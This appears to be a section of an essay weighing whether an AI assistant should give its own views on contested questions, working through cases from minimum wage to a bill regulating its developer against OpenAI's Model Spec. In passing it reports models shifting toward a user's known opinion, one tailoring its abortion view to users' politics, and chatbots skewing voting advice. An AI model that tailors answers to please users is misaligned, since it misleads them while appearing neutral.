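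| Request | Withhold | Disclose with a fair hearing | Let the evidence decide | Judge by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Describe the studies without a verdict | Give a reading of them and the best case against it | Be as confident as the studies warrant | Ask how big the rise is, and where |
| What do you think of the rifle ban? | Give both cases and no view | Give a view and the best case against it | May give a view but not press it | Either, depending on what the user wants |
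| Whom should I vote for? | Compare the candidates | Could name one and make the rival's case | Could name one but not press it | Compare the candidates |
| Is abortion wrong? (from a 15-year-old) | Give both cases | Could give a view and the best case against it | Could give a view but not press it | Give both cases and find out why the user asks |
| What do you think of a law on your developer? | Give both cases and mention the developer's interest | Give a view, the interest and the best case against the view | Be firm on the facts and mention the interest | Give both cases and mention the interest |

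OpenAI's rules sometimes give a different answer. The company rewrote its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Constantin also reports that OpenAI admits its models don't fully follow the new text yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The OpenAI examples below come from the October 2025 version, and the company may have changed some of them since.

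### Did the Holocaust happen?

Every position gives the same answer, which is that Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews.

When a user asks whether the Holocaust happened, "Yes, it happened" is a better reply than "I believe the Holocaust happened," which presents a fact as one person's opinion.

The positions could differ on what to do if the user doesn't accept the answer, since Hand wants teachers to persuade and OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to. Tillson gives two reasons for correcting false beliefs, even ones that make people happy. Someone else may correct them later, less carefully, and people infer other false beliefs from them. The second reason applies strongly to Holocaust denial, since a person who thinks the records are fake also has to believe that thousands of historians, archivists and witnesses have lied.

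An assistant can do most of what Hand wants without breaking OpenAI's rule. As long as the user keeps raising objections, it can keep answering them with evidence, such as the minutes of the January 1942 Wannsee Conference or the reports in which the mobile killing squads counted their victims. But if the user changes the subject, the assistant should let the matter drop, whereas a history teacher could return to it the next day.

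### Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs?

Economists have continued to disagree since the studies of New Jersey's restaurants. In 2019 Doruk Cengiz, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues examined 138 state-level minimum wage increases between 1979 and 2016 and found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the following five years. David Neumark and Peter Shirley then reviewed American research and reported that nearly 80 percent of studies pointed to some job losses, with stronger evidence for teenagers and less-educated workers.

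Economists can disagree even about a single policy. California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in April 2024. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated that this eliminated about 18,000 jobs, while Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy found no significant job losses.

An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

- *Withholding*: "Economists disagree. Some find that increases have cost almost no jobs, and others find losses, mainly among teenagers. I'd rather not say which side I find more convincing."
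- *Disclosing*: "I think moderate increases cost few jobs and very large ones cost more. Plenty of economists would disagree with the first part, because most American studies report at least some losses."
- *Advocating*: "Businesses always predict job losses and they're always wrong. A study of 138 increases found almost no effect. You should support the rise."

The advocating reply gives an accurate finding but leaves out the research that conflicts with it. It also addresses whether to support an increase, which the user didn't ask.

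The withholding reply is fair but less useful than it could be. A teacher acting as Stenhouse's neutral chair might have approved of it, but Weber probably wouldn't have, because he wanted lecturers to withhold their values, not their research findings. An assistant can weigh studies well, and a user who asks about jobs wants to know the result.

The best reply is close to the disclosing one but leaves out the "I think". The assistant could say that small increases from a low level seem to eliminate few jobs, that a minimum close to what most local workers earn would probably eliminate many more, and that economists still dispute the size of both effects. This is what Tillson means by matching confidence to the evidence. It also avoids Ms Wishner's mistake, because the user learns what the claim covers and who disputes it.

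The size of the increase compared with local pay matters most here. A minimum of $15 is far below typical wages in San Francisco but close to them in parts of rural Mississippi, so the assistant should ask which place the user has in mind, or answer for both.

OpenAI's rule for factual questions leads to much the same reply. If the user then asks, "So should it go up?", that is a policy question, because the answer depends on how to weigh higher pay for many workers against lost jobs for some. Thomas Kelly would want the assistant to give its view, and Hand would allow it. OpenAI's example about taxing the wealthy suggests that the assistant should explain the trade-off without giving a view.

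### An adult asks about the rifle ban

This user has read the court cases and the arguments on both sides and now types, "what do you think?" Christopher Koper, who evaluated the 1994 ban for the US Justice Department, found that assault weapons had featured in about 2 percent of gun crimes before it, and no more than 8 percent by any estimate. Guns with large-capacity magazines, which the law also restricted, were more common. An assistant might reply:

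- *Withholding*: "I'd rather not take a side on this. But your answer seems to depend on whether saving a fairly small number of lives would justify restricting something that millions of owners do peacefully. Would you answer differently if the number were ten times larger?"
- *Disclosing*: "I lean slightly against bringing the ban back, because these rifles are used in a small share of gun crime and most of their owners will never hurt anyone. The best argument against me is that large magazines let a gunman kill more people before anyone can stop him, and I don't have a complete answer to it."
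- *Advocating*: "The ban should stay dead. It did nothing last time. Tell me which arguments for it you still find convincing and I'll show you what's wrong with them."

"It did nothing last time" is also political seepage, because it presents a disputed finding about a small effect as fact.

Most of the reasons for teachers to withhold their views don't apply here. The user is an adult who asked, nobody is grading her, and she has already done the thinking that an earlier answer might have disrupted. McAvoy notes that during Mr Ford's two weeks on guns, some students who had been sure of their views became less certain what good gun policy would be. If that has happened to this user, she is unlikely to adopt an assistant's opinion just because she has heard it. Kelly would favour the reply that gives an opinion, Hand would permit it, and McAvoy could defend either that reply or the one that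 withholds an opinion.

So the case for withholding rests mainly on how many people the assistant talks to and on the chance that it has no steady view to report. These reasons make the withholding reply the better default, but only slightly. It would be worse than the disclosing reply if it ended after the first sentence, because the user has done a lot of thinking and deserves something in return. The rest of the reply gives her a question that reveals the value judgement her answer depends on.

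The assistant also can't be sure the user has weighed both sides just because she says so. It could check by asking her for the best argument on each side, much as Mr Ford asked his students to argue for the view they rejected. Asking where she stands would be a bad way to check, since models tend to shift towards the user's opinion once they know it.

OpenAI's rules also point to withholding the opinion. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* lists "presenting political opinions as its own" as one of five kinds of bias, so the disclosing reply would count as biased however fairly it treated the other side. Oddly, the definitions make an exception for users who ask for one-sided coverage, but not for users who ask for the assistant's opinion.

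The October 2026 rewrite may have loosened this, since the model can now take a side when asked. However, 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, says the rule lets users explicitly request a particular viewpoint but forbids the model to guess which one they would like. It's unclear whether "What do you think?" counts as such a request, since it doesn't name a viewpoint the way "Argue against the ban" does.

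If it doesn't count, the user can easily get an essay against the ban but not one hesitant sentence of the assistant's own opinion. The essay would probably influence her more, because people seem to be persuaded mostly by facts and arguments. OpenAI can reply that she knows she asked for one side. That is true, but she would also know she had asked for an opinion.

### Whom should I vote for?

No position requires the assistant to name a candidate. The case against naming one is stronger than the case against giving an opinion on the rifle ban, because the same recommendation given to many thousands of voters could decide a close election. Kelly's and Hand's positions would allow a teacher to name a candidate, but even people who want teachers to share their views on policy often object to teachers saying who they vote for, as the student teacher Sue did.

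The assistant can still explain what the candidates propose, check their claims and ask what matters most to the user. If the user says, "I care about housing, taxes and schools, so who is closest to me?", the assistant can name a candidate, because it's comparing published positions with the user's own rather than expressing a preference.

Even comparing the candidates' positions with the user's can mislead. Suppose candidate A agrees with the user on taxes and schools, and candidate B agrees on housing. If every issue counts equally, A wins by two to one. If housing matters three times as much to the user as either of the others, B wins by three to two. The assistant should therefore ask the user how much each issue matters and show how the result depends on the answer, because otherwise it chooses the weights itself.

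Assistants have done badly at matching voters to parties. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting aids, using profiles of voters with different views. The chatbots put one of the same two parties first more than half the time. A user who got such an answer would have thought it reflected their own priorities.

OpenAI's rules support comparing candidates over recommending one. In a similar example, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. OpenAI approves of a reply that begins "Only you can decide" and rejects "Honestly? Yes" because it makes the decision for the user. OpenAI applies the same idea to predictions in a passage of the new Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes. GPT can help people reflect, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of their decision as one they have already made. So an assistant that has learned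 a user's politics over several months shouldn't just tell her that she's obviously a B voter.

In a harder version of the case, candidate B promises to take the vote away from a religious minority. An assistant that listed this promise alongside housing and taxes as just another difference between the candidates would be treating a settled question as open. According to McAvoy, schools may teach against views that undermine political equality, and OpenAI's exception for fundamental violations of human rights would presumably apply too. The assistant should say plainly that the promise is wrong. It still doesn't need to tell the user how to vote, although most users could guess what its judgment implies for their vote.

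### A 15-year-old asks whether abortion is wrong

Stenhouse designed the neutral chair for pupils of about this age and for controversial questions like this one. The user is young, has asked for help with schoolwork and may take the assistant's answer as the correct one. These facts all favour withholding an opinion. Kelly's position would still allow the assistant to give a view, but its defenders rely on the teacher knowing the pupils and being able to see how they react.

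A good reply would explain the main arguments and leave the pupil some of the work. It could present Don Marquis's argument that abortion is wrong because it deprives a fetus of a future like ours. It could set this against Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that being a person wouldn't give a fetus a right to use somebody else's body. The assistant could then ask the pupil which premise in each argument seems weakest.

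Small remarks can undo an assistant's neutrality. Tillson uses the term "micro-directivity" for comments such as "that's right", and for challenging one student's claim while letting another's pass. An assistant does the same if it writes "Great point!" under the pupil's argument for abortion rights and "Some people would disagree" under the argument against. It should judge the reasoning on both sides by the same standard.

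If the teacher has set a persuasive essay, the pupil is supposed to argue one side. The assistant can then help the pupil strengthen that argument without writing it, and ask how an opponent would answer.

Some 15-year-olds who ask whether abortion is wrong are pregnant, or have a friend who is, and may not say so. If anything in the conversation suggests this, the assistant should gently ask whether the question is only for school. If it isn't, none of the positions would have the assistant give a moral verdict, but the pupil may urgently need facts. These include how far along the pregnancy is, where to find a doctor, and what the law allows, which in the United States has depended heavily on the state since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. They are momentous facts in Tillson's sense, since a mistake about them could do serious harm. The assistant should also encourage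 the pupil to talk to an adult they trust.

OpenAI's rules lead to a similar answer for users of any age, but age affects how the assistant handles the personal version of the question. OpenAI said in December 2025 that if it wasn't confident about a user's age, ChatGPT would default to the under-18 experience and let adults verify their age. That is sensible here, since an adult loses very little by getting a careful answer.

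OpenAI's models may not follow these rules in practice. In Timoneda's tests, GPT-5.5 adapted its opinion on abortion to the user's politics, so a pupil who began by describing a religious family might get a different moral answer than a classmate with the same homework would.

### A law on the assistant's own developer

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive AI models test them for the ability to cause catastrophes. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposed it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September. Anyone who asked both assistants about the bill would have been using the products of two companies that disagreed about it.

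Suppose that a user asks about a similar bill, and that the assistant's developer has lobbied against it. The assistant could reply:

- *Withholding*: "The company that made me would have to obey this law and has lobbied against it, so I'd rather not give a view. I can explain its objections and what the bill's supporters say in reply."
- *Disclosing*: "I lean towards the bill, because developers have reasons to overlook problems that outside testers would report. You should know that the company that made me opposes it. Its best argument is that nobody yet agrees on what the tests should measure, and that's a serious problem."
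- *Advocating*: "This bill would bury small companies in paperwork and help foreign rivals. Ask your senator to vote no."

The advocating reply is the worst in these cases, because the user gets an argument made on someone else's behalf without being told whose. It would be almost as bad even if everything in it were true.

Under all four positions, the assistant should mention the developer's interest. They differ over whether it should then give a view. The case for withholding one is stronger here than it was for the rifle ban, because users can't easily correct for the interest when they may not know which way it pushes. A costly rule can hurt a large developer or protect it from smaller competitors who can't afford to comply. An opinion against the developer's apparent interest might also seem braver and more trustworthy than it is, since the developer benefits commercially when its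 assistant looks independent.

An assistant that withholds its view of the bill should still correct factual errors about it. If the developer claims that the bill covers every start-up, but the text exempts companies below a certain size, the assistant should say that the claim is false.

OpenAI's rules deal well with part of this case. They require the assistant to write a critique of OpenAI on request, and refusing because OpenAI made the assistant counts as a violation. By default, the assistant also must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. A developer's lobbying seems to qualify, so the assistant should mention it unprompted. OpenAI has also said that it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, though a user can't easily check this in a particular answer.

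Under another OpenAI rule, an assistant pressed to pick a side should remind the user that its reply doesn't necessarily reflect the developer's point of view. The reminder is harmless on most topics, but if the assistant has just argued against a bill that OpenAI also opposes, it makes the answer sound more independent than it may be. The assistant should instead state the company's actual position, if it can find it.

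The user may not know who the developer is, because many businesses build apps on other companies' models. A newspaper might instruct its assistant to keep the name of the underlying model confidential. The assistant could still say that a company with a stake in the bill made the model, and direct the user to the legislative staff's analysis.
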